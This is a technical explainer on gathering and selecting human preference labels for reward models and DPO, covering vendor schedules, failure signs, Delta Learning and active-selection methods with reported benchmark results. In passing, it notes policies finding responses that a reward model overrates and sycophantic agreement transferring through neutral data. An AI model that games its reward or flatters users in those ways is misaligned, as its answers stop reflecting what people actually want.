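*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how a team repeatedly improved chat models that were already in use. The team retrained its reward model whenever a new batch of preference data arrived and tested each version on both new and old batches.

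Adding a batch consistently improved accuracy on that batch and had little effect on accuracy for earlier batches, without lowering it. *CharacterFlywheel* concludes that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences. A team that tests a new reward model only on old data could therefore miss most of the benefit of the latest labels.

Some of a reward model's improvement on the held-out part of a batch might not carry over to later batches. Comparisons from the same week often share labelers, prompts and deployed models, so the reward model can do better by learning patterns specific to that week. The next batch is a stricter test if the team evaluates the reward model on it before using any of it for training.

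The project credits its success in combining batches to changing its annotation guidelines only when the product required it. If labelers are told to prefer thorough answers in the first month and brief ones in the third, the same pair could get opposite labels, and a reward model trained on both months would learn a preference somewhere in between.

Sometimes a team has to change its guidelines. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, would have had to tell their labelers to penalize copying. Before mixing old and new labels, a team can have labelers judge a few hundred old pairs again under the new guidelines. Ordinary disagreement could easily explain a change in 5% of the labels, but if 40% change, the team should relabel or drop the affected part of the old data. Having some pairs judged again under the old guidelines also helps, since labelers don't always agree with their earlier choices.

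### Working with a vendor's schedule

Most teams hire labelers through a vendor, whose schedule may not match their own. In the six-week contract that Lambert describes, the first weeks are for agreeing on what good labels look like, and the team should expect to throw away more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. The team hopes to see the model improve by week 4 or 5.

Training time limits how many real rounds fit into such a contract. Suppose labelers finish a batch every Friday, and the team needs the whole following week to train and check a new policy:

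| Week | Batches used to train the policy that labelers see |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None |
| 3 | Batch 1 |
| 4 | Batches 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Batches 1 to 3 |
| 6 | Batches 1 to 4 |

Labelers see only four updated policies, and the contract ends before they can judge one trained on the last two batches. If the team discards the first two batches for poor quality, they see only two useful updates. A team should therefore save part of its budget for a final comparison after the contract ends.

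A team can't easily ask the vendor to wait, because vendors plan their labelers' work weeks or months ahead. Specialists in mathematics or programming have to be reserved weeks in advance. New customers may also have to wait, because vendors tend to favor customers with large budgets and well-known names. Lambert says that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until customers threatened legal or financial action.

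The team should have its whole training process working before the first delivery. If it spends three weeks after that fixing file formats and evaluation scripts, it can't tell the vendor what to improve while labelers are still working, and the data becomes stale. To rehearse, the team can split a public preference dataset into two mock batches, run every step, and measure how long a round takes.

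A small first batch limits how much a team loses to early mistakes. Llama 2's first batch contained only 0.4% of the final total, so Meta could have thrown it all away without losing much. Starting small may be hard, because vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, which encourages a team to buy more before it knows whether the labels are good.

Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of preference data never gets used in a final model. He describes a failure in which an inexperienced team reaches the last weeks without any clear improvement. The labelers are already booked, so the team has to keep collecting comparisons from models it doesn't trust.

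### Signs that a round has failed

The most direct test of a new policy is whether labelers prefer its responses to the old one's. Touvron and colleagues got this comparison with almost no extra work by sampling from both models in the next round. With 1,000 such pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a win rate of 56% is clear progress but 51% isn't. If the new policy loses, the team can go back to the old one for the next batch while looking for the cause.

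The size of the improvement should also match what the reward model predicts. If the new policy's responses score 1 point higher than the old policy's, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that labelers will choose them 73% of the time. If labelers choose them only 60% of the time, the real difference is about 0.4 points, and more than half of the measured gain isn't real. The new policy has probably found responses that the reward model overrates, and these are good candidates for the next batch.

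Meta used a second reward model, trained on various public datasets, to check whether the first one's scores had drifted from human preferences, and found no drift. A second reward model can be useful between batches, when new human labels aren't available, but it may overrate the same responses as the first if both learned from similar data.

If accuracy on older test sets falls after the team adds a new batch, the new labels may conflict with the old ones, perhaps because of new guidelines or a new group of labelers. If accuracy on the new batch doesn't improve either, the new labels may be too noisy to learn from. The team should check accuracy within each rating before blaming the labelers, since a larger share of near ties would by itself lower overall accuracy.

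A sudden rise in near ties is a good sign if both responses now do what the prompt asks, but a bad one if the deployed models have become nearly identical or both responses fail in the same way. To find out which, the team can have labelers rate each response in 200 near ties on its own. High ratings suggest that the prompts have become too easy, while low ratings suggest that the team should add responses from another model or have labelers write better ones.

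Average scores can also hide the loss of a particular skill. Meta noticed Llama 2's trouble with rhymes by reading its responses. Such losses would be easier to spot if every new policy answered a fixed set of prompts, with perhaps 50 for each important skill.

The same responses can show that the model is developing bad habits. In the early rounds of Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in its training data, much of which its models had written. It removed or changed some examples and limited how many contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". Counting these phrases and measuring average response length in each round would show a habit spreading before it became common in the training data.

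## Choosing which pairs to label

Eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs, so a team with 10,000 prompts has 280,000 pairs to choose from but may have money for only 10,000 labels. It can choose pairs by a fixed rule, such as taking two responses at random, or by active selection, which uses a model's current estimates to find the pairs whose labels would be most informative to the model.

### Four fixed rules

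Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe four fixed rules, which they apply to a pool of responses from 30 open models:

- **Random:** take any two responses.
- **Best against random:** have a judge score four responses drawn at random, then pair the top one with one of the other three. UltraFeedback's pairs come from this rule.
- **Best against worst:** have a judge score every response and pair the two extremes.
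- **Large against small:** take one response from a large model and one from a small model of the same family, and count the large model's response as the preferred one.

The rules produce very different quality gaps. If the quality of the responses to a prompt follows a bell curve, the average gaps in standard deviations are as follows:

| Rule | Responses to judge | Average quality gap |
|---|---|---|
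| Random | 2 | 1.1 |
| Best of four against random | 4 | 1.4 |
| Best against worst of four | 4 | 2.1 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 30 | 4.1 |
| Large against small | 0 | Depends on the two models |

UltraFeedback's rule of pairing the best of four responses with a random other one doubles the judging but widens the quality gap only slightly, because the random response is often decent. Pairing the best of the four with the worst would widen the gap much more, but the rejected responses would be less varied. The worst of 30 responses may be empty or in the wrong language, and a policy learns little from such easy rejections.

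Pairing the best response with the worst makes sense with a model judge, which can score 30 responses cheaply. If people have to read all 30 to find the extremes, the team pays for far more work than one comparison requires. A reward model could find the extremes, but labelers would then get the pairs whose order it predicts most confidently, and most of their labels would only confirm its scores.

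### Delta Learning

The large-against-small rule needs no labels. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that it works because preference training depends on the difference between two responses, which they call the delta. They claim that a model can improve on a pair even when imitating the preferred response wouldn't help because it is no better than what the model already writes. The model can still learn what makes that response better than the other one.

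They first tested this on something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 per response before training:

| Training | Headings per response afterward |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred over 3 | 6.1 |

Both responses in the "3 over 2" pairs had fewer headings than the model already wrote, yet after DPO training on these pairs the model wrote far more, eventually turning nearly every word into a heading. It had learned from the pairs to add headings, but not how many were too many.

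In a second experiment, the paired responses differed in general quality instead of headings. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the training data contained no responses better than the model's own.

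For the main experiment, Geng and colleagues took the 271,000 prompts in Tülu 3's preference data and replaced the responses with pairs from two small models. They then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on the pairs with DPO:

| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

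The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the model it helped to train. GPT-4o's judgments for the original data had cost about $10,000. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the best of their small-model datasets, its labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule's.

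Geng and colleagues also paired seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible ways. Results improved as the average quality gap between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the policy worse than before training. They suspect that both responses in these pairs were much better than the policy's own, so making the rejected one less likely also discouraged good behavior.

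Pan and colleagues' results only partly fit this account, because using a better rejected response narrowed the gap but lowered their policy's score by at most three points.

### Why two weak models can teach a stronger one

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle to the true direction. Preference training moves the student along the better teacher's direction and away from the worse teacher's.

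Suppose the teachers' cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, and the student's is 0.8. Subtracting one teacher's direction from the other leaves a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along the true direction. This is positive even though both teachers are far worse than the student. The rest of the difference is error, and the student improves if

(α₁ − α₂)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where α₁ and α₂ are the teachers' cosines, α₀ is the student's, and the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. Here the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If the errors are unrelated, the right side is typically about 0.007 in 10,000 dimensions but about 0.2 in ten, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular.

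A lot depends on the errors being unrelated. A large model and a small one from the same family can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality, and those differences appear in every pair.

### Use in SmolLM3 and Olmo 3

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason first. For the reasoning mode, the team used Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, and trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO. For direct answers, it used Tülu 3's judged pairs. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, say that the SmolLM3 team "converged to a similar preference data setup", so the model is better seen as a parallel to Delta Learning than as a test of it.

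*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that reinforcement learning helped the reasoning model more after DPO on high-contrast pairs than directly after supervised fine-tuning. According to Geng and Lambert, the project arrived at its final preference data by adding weak models to the pool that the judge scored, using the worst response as the rejected one, and including pairs labeled by model size.

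The slides also list side effects. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, a fault that two responses from the same outside model family can easily share. Scores on hallucination tests improved, but the models seemed to hallucinate more in use. The slides also mention length bias as a source of trouble.

### When the label gives away the model

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how a single pair of models can teach the wrong lesson. If the large model shows some feature in a share p₁ of its responses and the small model in a share p₂, a classifier that looks only at that feature can predict the label with accuracy

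½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

For example, if the large model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the small one 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. More data doesn't help, because the same shortcut applies across prompts.

Having people label the pairs would weaken the shortcut without removing it. If labelers prefer the large model's response 80% of the time, whether or not it has bullet points, the accuracy of the bullet-point rule falls from 75% to 65%.

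Curci and colleagues tested responses from single pairs of models, using the prompts from an OLMo 2 preference dataset. The original dataset used responses from many models and a model judge. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2 1B SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on responses from only two models lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over the model pairs they tried. The preferred response was longer in 82% of the response pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in the original data.

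Training on pairs from two OLMo 2 models also gave poor results, even though the preferred response was longer less than half the time. Formatting was another clue to which response was preferred. On school math problems, a classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, ranked a preferred response above a rejected one 83% of the time for a pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

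Using more models helped even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew each pair from two different tiers. Three of the four models did better when trained on these pairs than on the average single pair, but still much worse than when trained on the judged data.

It's unclear why Geng and colleagues were so much more successful. Training on responses from one pair of Qwen models raised their OLMo 2 7B SFT model's score from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the result with OLMo 2's own preference data. The two studies trained different models, so comparing their data directly would require training the same starting model on each set of pairs.

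*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of answers to 3,500 math problems. The model's accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whether the preferred and rejected answers were correct or not. Even pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one helped slightly, so something other than correctness must have produced much of the gain. Unwanted traits may pass to the policy in the same way. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a tendency to agree with users can transfer even through neutral data.

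### How much a label can teach

Statistics offers a more general way to estimate a pair's value before anyone labels it. Suppose the reward model describes each response by numerical features φ(x, y) and computes the reward as their weighted sum. In a real reward model, these features are the outputs of the last hidden layer. Δφ denotes the features of response A minus those of response B, and p is the probability that a labeler prefers A.

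The label ℓ is 1 if the labeler prefers A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the weights is

(ℓ − p) Δφ

This is the pull that one label exerts on the weights. On average it is zero when the weights are right, and its variance is the Fisher information of the comparison:

I = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

Here Δφ Δφᵀ is the matrix of products of each pair of feature differences. The more total information a team gets from its comparisons, the more precisely it can estimate the weights.

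The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the quality gap:

| Reward gap | p | p(1 − p) | Labels worth one label on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 5.5 |

The last column assumes that the feature differences stay the same. At a gap of 3, labelers nearly always choose the better response, so the label seldom adds much to what the model already predicts.

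A tie between two near copies provides almost no information, because Δφ is close to zero. The most informative ties are between responses that differ a lot but have equal rewards. Suppose a safety warning adds 2 points to an answer's reward and each digression subtracts half a point. An answer with the warning and four digressions ties with an answer that has neither, so labels on this pair show how many digressions people will accept to get the warning.

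When two responses differ in only one feature, they can't differ a lot and still tie. If that feature has a weight of 1, the reward gap equals the feature difference Δφ, and the information is Δφ² p(1 − p). This is 0 at a gap of 0, 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.44 at 2.4, and 0.17 at 5. The most informative pair is therefore one that the better response wins 92% of the time, so labeling near ties is a poor strategy here even in theory.

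### Near ties against wide gaps

Fisher information generally favors near ties, while Delta Learning favors a clear gap. One reason for the disagreement is that Fisher information measures how well a team can refine a reward model that is already roughly right, whereas DPO starts with a policy that treats every pair as even. Each label then pushes the policy toward whichever response won. At a gap of 3, about 95 of 100 labels push it toward the better response, compared with 73 at a gap of 1. At a tie, the pushes cancel out.

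The true p is also unknown, so the team has to use its reward model's estimate, which is least reliable where labels would help most. Suppose a reward model overrates length and gives the longer of two equally good answers a 95% chance of winning. The estimated p(1 − p) is then 0.0475, when the true value is 0.25. The formula would rank this pair low, although half of its labels would strongly contradict the model.

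Labelers' bad habits also affect near ties more. If a tired labeler treats the longer response as half a point better than it is, an equally good shorter response wins 38% of the time instead of 50%. If the shorter response is actually 3 points better, it wins 92% of the time instead of 95%. A reward model trained mostly on near ties could therefore learn a lot about the labelers' habits. Meta's final reward models could barely predict the labels for Llama 2's near ties.

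Choosing who labels each pair can ease this problem. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each labeler has a reliability β, and the probability of preferring A becomes σ(β × reward gap). The information from a label is then multiplied by β². At a tie, a careful labeler with β = 1 provides 0.25, about four times as much information as the 0.06 from a hurried labeler with β = 0.5. At a gap of 3, the figures are 0.045 and 0.037, so anyone can label the clear pairs, but near ties should go to the best labelers. The survey also describes methods that choose the pair and the labeler together.

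### Separating noise from ignorance

A reward model may predict 50% because people are split, as they might be over two equally good poems, or because it hasn't learned which response is better. More labels help much more in the second case, but a single reward model gives the same prediction in both.

An ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained separately, can tell them apart. Suppose four reward models predict the chance that a labeler prefers A in each of these pairs:

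| Pair | Four predictions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two poems | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two answers about a drug | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 |

The uncertainty of a prediction p, in bits, is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A 50% prediction has the maximum entropy, 1 bit. The expected information gain from a label is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. This difference measures the uncertainty that comes from the models' disagreement.

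For the poems, every model predicts 0.5, so the gain is H(0.5) − H(0.5) = 1 − 1 = 0. For the drug answers, H(0.1) and H(0.9) are both 0.469, and H(0.2) and H(0.8) are both 0.722. The gain is

1 − (0.469 + 0.469 + 0.722 + 0.722) / 4 = 1 − 0.595 ≈ 0.40 bits

The gain comes from reweighting the models after each label. If a labeler prefers A, weighting each model by the probability it gave that label shifts weight toward the two models that predicted 0.9 and 0.8, which raises the combined prediction from 0.5 to 0.75. For the poems, all four models gave the label the same probability, so their weights and the combined prediction stay the same.

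A gain of zero means only that the four models agree, and they may all be confidently wrong.

### Ensemble disagreement

Active selection by ensemble disagreement follows these steps:

1. Label a first batch of random pairs and train several reward models on it, with different starting weights or different subsets of the data.
2. Sample several responses to each new prompt and score each of them with every model.
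3. Convert the score differences into predicted preferences and calculate the expected gain for each pair.
4. Send the pairs with the largest gains to the labelers.
5. Retrain the models on all the labels and repeat.

Training several full language models as reward models takes a lot of compute. Melikidze and colleagues instead train an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model. This takes much less compute, but the small networks all depend on the same features, so none of them can detect a difference that the frozen model doesn't represent.

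An ensemble's average score for a response can serve as its reward, and the standard deviation of the scores as its uncertainty. Infomax uses the highest and lowest plausible scores for two responses to calculate a range for the probability that one beats the other, then picks the pair with the widest range. Suppose each score is uncertain by 0.5. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.8, the probability that A wins ranges from 31% to 77%. If A scores 4 and B scores 0, it ranges only from 95% to 99%, so Infomax would pick the first pair.

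Uncertainty about each response's score can mislead, because only the difference between scores affects the predicted preference. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 3 and 2, and another scores them at −1 and −2. Both models give A a 73% chance of being preferred. But each response's score has a standard deviation of 2 across the models, and combining one response's highest score with the other's lowest gives a range for A's chance from 5% to 99%. To avoid this, a team can subtract each model's average score for the prompt before measuring uncertainty, or measure how much the models disagree about the difference. Liu and colleagues list the variance of the reward difference as a common selection score.

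### D-optimal design

D-optimal design uses Fisher information to choose a whole batch of pairs. It needs only one reward model:

1. Run every candidate response through the reward model and store its features.
2. For each pair, calculate Δφ and the predicted p.
3. Add up the information from all the pairs already labeled in a matrix M. (Adding a small constant along its diagonal ensures that the next step works even when there are few labels.)
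4. Select the pair that most increases log det M, the logarithm of the matrix's determinant.
5. Add the selected pair's information to M and return to step 4 until the batch is full.

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. The increase from one more pair is

log(1 + p(1 − p) Δφᵀ M⁻¹ Δφ)

The term M⁻¹ is large in directions that past comparisons have barely tested, so the method favors pairs that differ in those directions. It can select new pairs without waiting for labels on earlier ones, because the predicted information doesn't depend on which response wins.

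The features of a model the size of LLaMA 7B have 4,096 dimensions, as Liu and colleagues note, so M has about 17 million entries, which is manageable. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the features as fixed, but training the whole reward model changes them. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design depends only on the size of the uncertainty. The same is true of G-optimal design, a related method that reduces the largest uncertainty about any one pair. Suppose the reward model estimates one gap as 2.0 ± 1.5 and another as 0.2 ± 0.5. The first gap is three times as uncertain, but its whole range is above zero, so the team already knows which response is better. The second range includes zero,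 so either response in that pair could be better.

They therefore divide the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its true gap and choose comparisons that reduce the largest of these ratios. Because the true gap is unknown, their algorithm has to approximate this rule as it learns. Like p(1 − p), the rule favors near ties, but for a different reason: the team wants to predict the winner of every pair.

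Finding the better response in a pair can take a great many labels when the two are close in quality. If a team could learn only from repeated labels on the same pair, it would need about 14 to be reasonably sure of the winner at a reward gap of 1, but about 1,500 at a gap of 0.1. A reward model also learns from similar pairs, so the real numbers would be lower. But a policy that picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses does almost as well, so the labels might be more useful on other pairs.

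### Double Thompson sampling

Double Thompson sampling looks for the best response to each prompt instead of learning every difference between responses. It comes from research on dueling bandits, in which a gambler chooses two slot machines at a time and learns only which did better. In Melikidze and colleagues' version, the responses to a prompt take the place of the machines.

1. Draw one plausible reward function, for example by picking a model from the ensemble at random.
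2. Select the response that it scores highest.
3. Draw another reward function independently and select the response that it scores highest.
4. If both draws select the same response, draw again. Otherwise, have a labeler compare the two.

Suppose three of the four reward models rank response A first and the fourth ranks B first. The labeler will compare A with B. If every model ranks a third response, C, last, the labeler will never see C. Leaving out C makes sense for a team looking for the best response, but it gives the reward model few examples of bad ones. Melikidze and colleagues' reversed version, DRTS, pairs a likely best response with a likely worst one, and their DeltaUCB method similarly selects pairs with wide quality gaps.

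The method needs every model's score for every response before labeling begins. It also needs a fallback, such as taking the runner-up, for cases where all the models agree on the best response. Otherwise it would keep drawing forever.

### Prompt entropy and reward margin

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, study a method for DPO that needs no separate reward model. It first chooses prompts by the policy's uncertainty, then chooses pairs by the difference in the policy's implicit rewards:

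1. Sample M responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Estimate the policy's entropy for the prompt as −(1/M) Σ log π(y|x), summed over the M responses, and keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
3. Calculate DPO's implicit reward r(x, y) for each response to these prompts.
4. Keep the pairs with the largest reward margin |r(x, A) − r(x, B)| and have them labeled.
5. Train the policy on the labels with DPO and repeat.

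The entropy filter tends to favor long responses because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. A 300-token response with an average negative log-probability of 0.5 per token totals 150, while a 50-token response with an average of 1 totals 50. The filter would keep the prompt with the long response, although the policy was less certain of each token, on average, in the short one. Dividing by the number of tokens would prevent this.

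The margin filter can't do anything in the first round, when every implicit reward is still 0. In later rounds it selects pairs that the policy already ranks with confidence, rather than near ties. At a margin of 3, DPO gives a comparison a weight of 0.05 if the label agrees with the policy's ranking and 0.95 if it doesn't. Most of the useful labels are therefore those that correct a ranking the policy was confident about.

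### What each method needs before labeling

| Method | Models | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | None | None |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several reward models | Every model's score for every response, then the expected gain for each pair |
| D-optimal design | One reward model | Features for every response, p for every pair, and a matrix that changes with each selection |
| Double Thompson sampling | Several reward models, or another way to draw plausible rewards | Scores for every response |
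| Entropy and margin | The policy and its reference model | Each response's probability under both models |

All the active methods also require generating more responses than will be labeled. If a team selects one pair from eight responses per prompt, it generates and scores six responses that no labeler will see. Methods that use a reward model also need some initial labels, which usually come from random pairs.

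Labelers may have to wait while the team retrains its models, scores new responses and selects the next batch of pairs. This delay can be as much of a problem as the computation. Larger batches reduce the delays, but the team then selects the later pairs in each batch without the labels from the earlier ones, which could have improved its estimates.

### Why batches need variety

If a team scores every pair separately and labels the top 1,000, many of those labels may address the same question. Suppose the team's reward models disagree about whether a medical answer should mention rare side effects. Hundreds of pairs that differ on this point could score near the top, although the first few dozen labels might settle it.

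In the drug example, one label had an expected gain of 0.40 bits. Two labels on copies of the same pair have a combined gain of only 0.62 bits, because by the second label the team already has some idea of which models to trust. If the second pair instead divides the models differently, with predictions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 in the same order, its gain alone is still 0.40 bits, but the combined gain rises to 0.81 bits because the two labels provide almost no overlapping information.

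D-optimal design automatically accounts for redundancy between pairs. Suppose M starts as the identity matrix, there are two features, and both responses in every pair are equally likely to be preferred. A pair with feature differences of 2 and 0 would increase the log determinant by log 2, or 0.69. A pair with differences of 0 and 1.8 would increase it by 0.59. Ranking pairs by these individual gains would put a copy of the first pair ahead of the second pair. But once the first pair is in the batch, a copy would add only 0.41, while the second pair would still add 0.59, so the method selects the second pair next.

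The other methods need an explicit diversity term. A team can subtract a penalty from a pair's score when its features resemble those of pairs already in the batch, much as Jinnai and Honda's method penalizes two similar responses to one prompt. It is simpler to group the pairs by topic and by how the responses differ, then take the highest-scoring few from each group. The differences matter as much as the topics, since the labels for a hundred pairs on a hundred subjects can all measure whether people prefer the longer answer.

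## Testing selected pairs against random pairs

A fair test of active selection trains two models on the same number of labels, one on selected pairs and the other on random pairs, and compares what they learn. Random pairs are a stronger baseline than they sound because choosing them takes almost no work and a reward model's errors can't affect which pairs the labelers see.

### Early tests

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare clips one or two seconds long. They trained an ensemble of reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. To test this rule, they replaced the people with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, and compared selected pairs with random ones, using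 700 labels per robotics task and 5,500 per game. They call the rule a crude approximation and report that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance".

Later experiments with simulated robots gave milder results. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), selecting by disagreement helped with some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference to others. *LEMUR* (2026) selected the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than it needed. This helped modestly, but random pairs achieved most of the possible improvement, and the amount of behavior shown in each comparison mattered far more than which pairs the method chose.

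The advantage over random selection also depends on how many labels a team starts with. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement beat random selection on a simulated running task after 25, 50 or 100 initial labels, with the largest gain after 50. The paper suggests that 25 labels were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement was informative, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without any selection.

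In the first careful test on language models, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to select from real human comparisons of summaries. One rule took the comparisons on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. Another picked a member of the ensemble at random and took the example to which it gave the highest reward. Neither did significantly better than random selection. Gleave and Irving then used artificial data for which they knew exactly how much of the uncertainty was noise. Even in the best case, the ensemble's estimates of the uncertainty that was not noise were only weakly correlated with the true values, which probably explains why neither rule helped. Selecting by such estimates is close to random selection but takes more compute.

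Interest revived in 2024. Melikidze and colleagues credit several papers, including *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, with using uncertainty about rewards to fine-tune models on fewer labels. They also credit *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) with adapting double Thompson sampling to reward models. But they note that these studies usually tested either reward models or policies, often within one model family, so it was hard to tell which methods would work elsewhere.

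### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing pairs from the same candidates. Thirty open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback at temperature 1. Each method chose one pair per prompt. For every method except the large-against-small rule, which didn't use a judge, Qwen3-235B rated the responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one. After every 64 prompts, the active methods retrained an ensemble of 20 small networks on the labels collected so far.

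The team used the ensemble only to choose pairs. They tested each finished dataset's usefulness by training Tülu 3 8B SFT on it with DPO and, separately, training a new reward model on it from the same starting point.

The team's own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, begin with a plausible range for each response's reward, which is the ensemble's average score plus or minus one or two standard deviations.

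- **DRTS** (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random score for each response from its range and takes the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and takes the response with the lowest, drawing again if this is the same response.
- **DeltaUCB** (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound") takes the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow. It maximizes σ(upper(A) − lower(B)), where upper(A) is the top of A's range and lower(B) is the bottom of B's.

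Suppose a prompt has four responses with these ranges:

| Response | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.3 to −0.7 |
| D | −0.5 | −2 to 1 |

A and C have the best and worst averages, but DeltaUCB pairs B with D because their scores could be as much as 5 points apart. DRTS pairs A with C 44% of the time and B with D 11% of the time, and otherwise takes one response from each of these pairs. Both methods therefore favor a wide gap while still testing responses whose ensemble scores are uncertain.

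The table shows how the judge rated the responses in each dataset, and how much the starting model improved when trained on that dataset. The DPO column averages four tests: GSM8K (school math), IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored 0.506 on these and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Selection method | Preferred response's rating | Rejected response's rating | Gain after DPO | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
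|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four against random | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large against small | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
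| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

MaxMinLCB is another method from research on dueling bandits. It looks for the response that does best in its worst matchup and pairs it with the rival most likely to beat it.

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as designed. But they paired one excellent response with another, and the policy learned less from these pairs than from random ones. Infomax instead mostly compared mediocre responses, because the ensemble's uncertainty was highest for small, older models, whose answers are erratic.

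The gain from DPO follows the difference between the two ratings quite closely. Methods with a gap below 1 point gained at most 0.046, while those with a gap above 1.6 gained at least 0.111. Widening the gap further, up to 3.3 points, brought no more improvement. The benefit of a wider gap also leveled off in the Delta Learning experiments.

This pattern does not hold for the reward models. The large-against-small rule produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model, probably because every pair contrasted the same two Qwen models. Random pairs did well, and Melikidze and colleagues conclude from this that diversity matters more than a wide gap when training a reward model.

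DRTS and DeltaUCB also needed far fewer labels. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs they selected gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset built without active selection.

### How solid the gains are

AlpacaEval 2 contributes a lot to the DPO averages because its scores change much more than those on the other tests. Without it, DRTS has a smaller but still clear advantage, gaining 0.083 compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

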